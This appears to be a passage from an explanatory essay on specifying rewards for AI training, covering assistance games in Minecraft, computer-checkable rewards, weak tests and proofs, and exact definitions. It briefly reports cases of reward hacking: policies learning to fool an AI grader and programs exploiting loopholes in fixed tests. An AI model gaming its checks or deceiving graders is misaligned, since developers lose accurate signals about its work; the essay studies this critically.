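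*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. The person has a plan of the house, and the assistant has to guess it from what the person builds. There are over 10^400 possible houses. One part of the assistant's network predicts the plan, another predicts the person's next action, and a search algorithm uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

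The researchers also needed a simulated person for the assistant to practise with. Simulations that only tried to build the house efficiently were much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people, trained a network to imitate them, and combined it with some planning. With this simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the person's own actions from 245 to 179. Real people who built with the assistant rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. If a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would often remove the other misplaced blocks.

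The training didn't use anyone's approval, because the simulation had the plan and could count the correct blocks. For most things people want from an AI system, no such plan exists. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) similarly assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. It lets the person's preferences change, but only in ways settled before the game begins, so the assistant can't influence them. These assumptions leave out cases where the person judging can't see what happened or can be influenced by the system.

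Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how the method might apply to language models. One AI system would play a user with a task in mind, and another, given a description of the task, would decide at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it could still gain by fooling the AI grader, as Liu and colleagues' policies learned to do. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues propose tests that the user never sees, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs that the user hasn't noticed.

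### Rewards that a computer can check

Many developers already use such tests as the whole reward. A maths answer is rewarded if it matches the known solution, a program if it passes its tests, and a formal proof if a proof checker accepts it. No judge has to assess each attempt, so a confident tone doesn't increase the reward.

These rewards became a standard part of training for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek used them for maths and programming when training R1, released in January 2025, and added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in a later stage. Large developers seldom publish how they divide training between the two kinds of reward, so the overall share of each is hard to estimate.

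If T is the result of the check, the error of the reward is T − V, which depends on how well the check captures what the developer wanted. For example, a developer might reward a program if a computer can prove that it always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The developer can add that the output must contain exactly the items that went in, which does define sorting. But a program could still meet that definition by trying every possible order until it finds the right one. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, so the program would be correct but too slow to use.

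Software tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only some inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 71% chance of passing 34 randomly chosen tests, the average number that Wen and colleagues used. Training on a fixed set of tests makes this worse, because it favours any program that passes them, including one that works only on the tested inputs or exploits a loophole. Many programs exploited a loophole in Beigi and colleagues' experiment.

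A fixed check still relies on a person's judgement, but the person uses it when writing the check rather than when reading each answer. Other people can examine the check before training begins, and any flaw they find needs fixing only once. But the check can't catch a strange answer that its author never imagined, such as an empty list, whereas a person reading that answer might.

Many goals, such as writing a good poem or giving fair advice about a quarrel, have no automatic check. Often a computer can check only part of a task. It can test whether a program runs correctly, for example, but not whether a colleague will understand the code. If the developer rewards only the part that can be checked, the rest may get worse, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of limited resources. If people's verdicts supply the reward for the rest, the reward again includes their errors.

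### Exact definitions

John Wentworth thinks some definitions are good enough to withstand any amount of optimisation. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he calls such a definition the "True Name" of a concept and argues that not every measure is an imperfect proxy.

His example is an electronic device that might leak secrets through stray radio signals. Suppose its designers make sure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. Correlation measures only how well a straight line describes a relationship, so an eavesdropper may still learn something. For example, if the internal signal, X, is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio signal, Y, is X², the correlation is zero because the positive and negative values of X cancel out, but anyone who picks up a 0 knows that X is 0.

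Mutual information detects every kind of relationship. It is

I(X; Y) = sum over all x and y of P(x, y) × log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))],

which comes to 0.92 bits in this example. It is zero only if P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y) for every pair of values. Picking up the radio signal then never changes the odds of any internal signal, so no analysis of it can reveal anything, however clever the eavesdropper is.

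This shows that an exact definition can exist, but the designers still have to apply it to the right thing. A device that leaks nothing by radio may still reveal its secrets through its power consumption. The designers have the true name of "this signal reveals nothing about that one", which is only part of what they mean by a secure device.

Wentworth accepts that people sometimes succeed without an exact definition. In a story he retells, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it made produced tiny ones, and when planners switched to total weight, it produced heavy lumps. Markets and reputation eventually led factories to make good nails, long before anyone had a robust mathematical account of markets or reputation. He thinks proceeding without an exact definition is a poor plan for powerful AI, because the failures look fine at first and people might not get another chance.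 Whether he is right depends on how quickly such failures would become irreversible, which the nail story doesn't address.

He also doubts that human values have a true name, and adds "insofar as such a thing exists" when he mentions one. He suggests researchers could instead look for a way to point to people's values without writing them down, or for an exact account of something narrower, such as "do what I mean".

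Defining V as a better-informed verdict points to a person's values in roughly this way, but nobody has a formula for better understanding. If people don't have one set of true values, there may be no exact formula. Some parts of success may still have an exact formula. For example, a computer could check that wiring instructions connect the earth wire to the right terminal, but not whether the man with the lamp will find them clear enough to follow.
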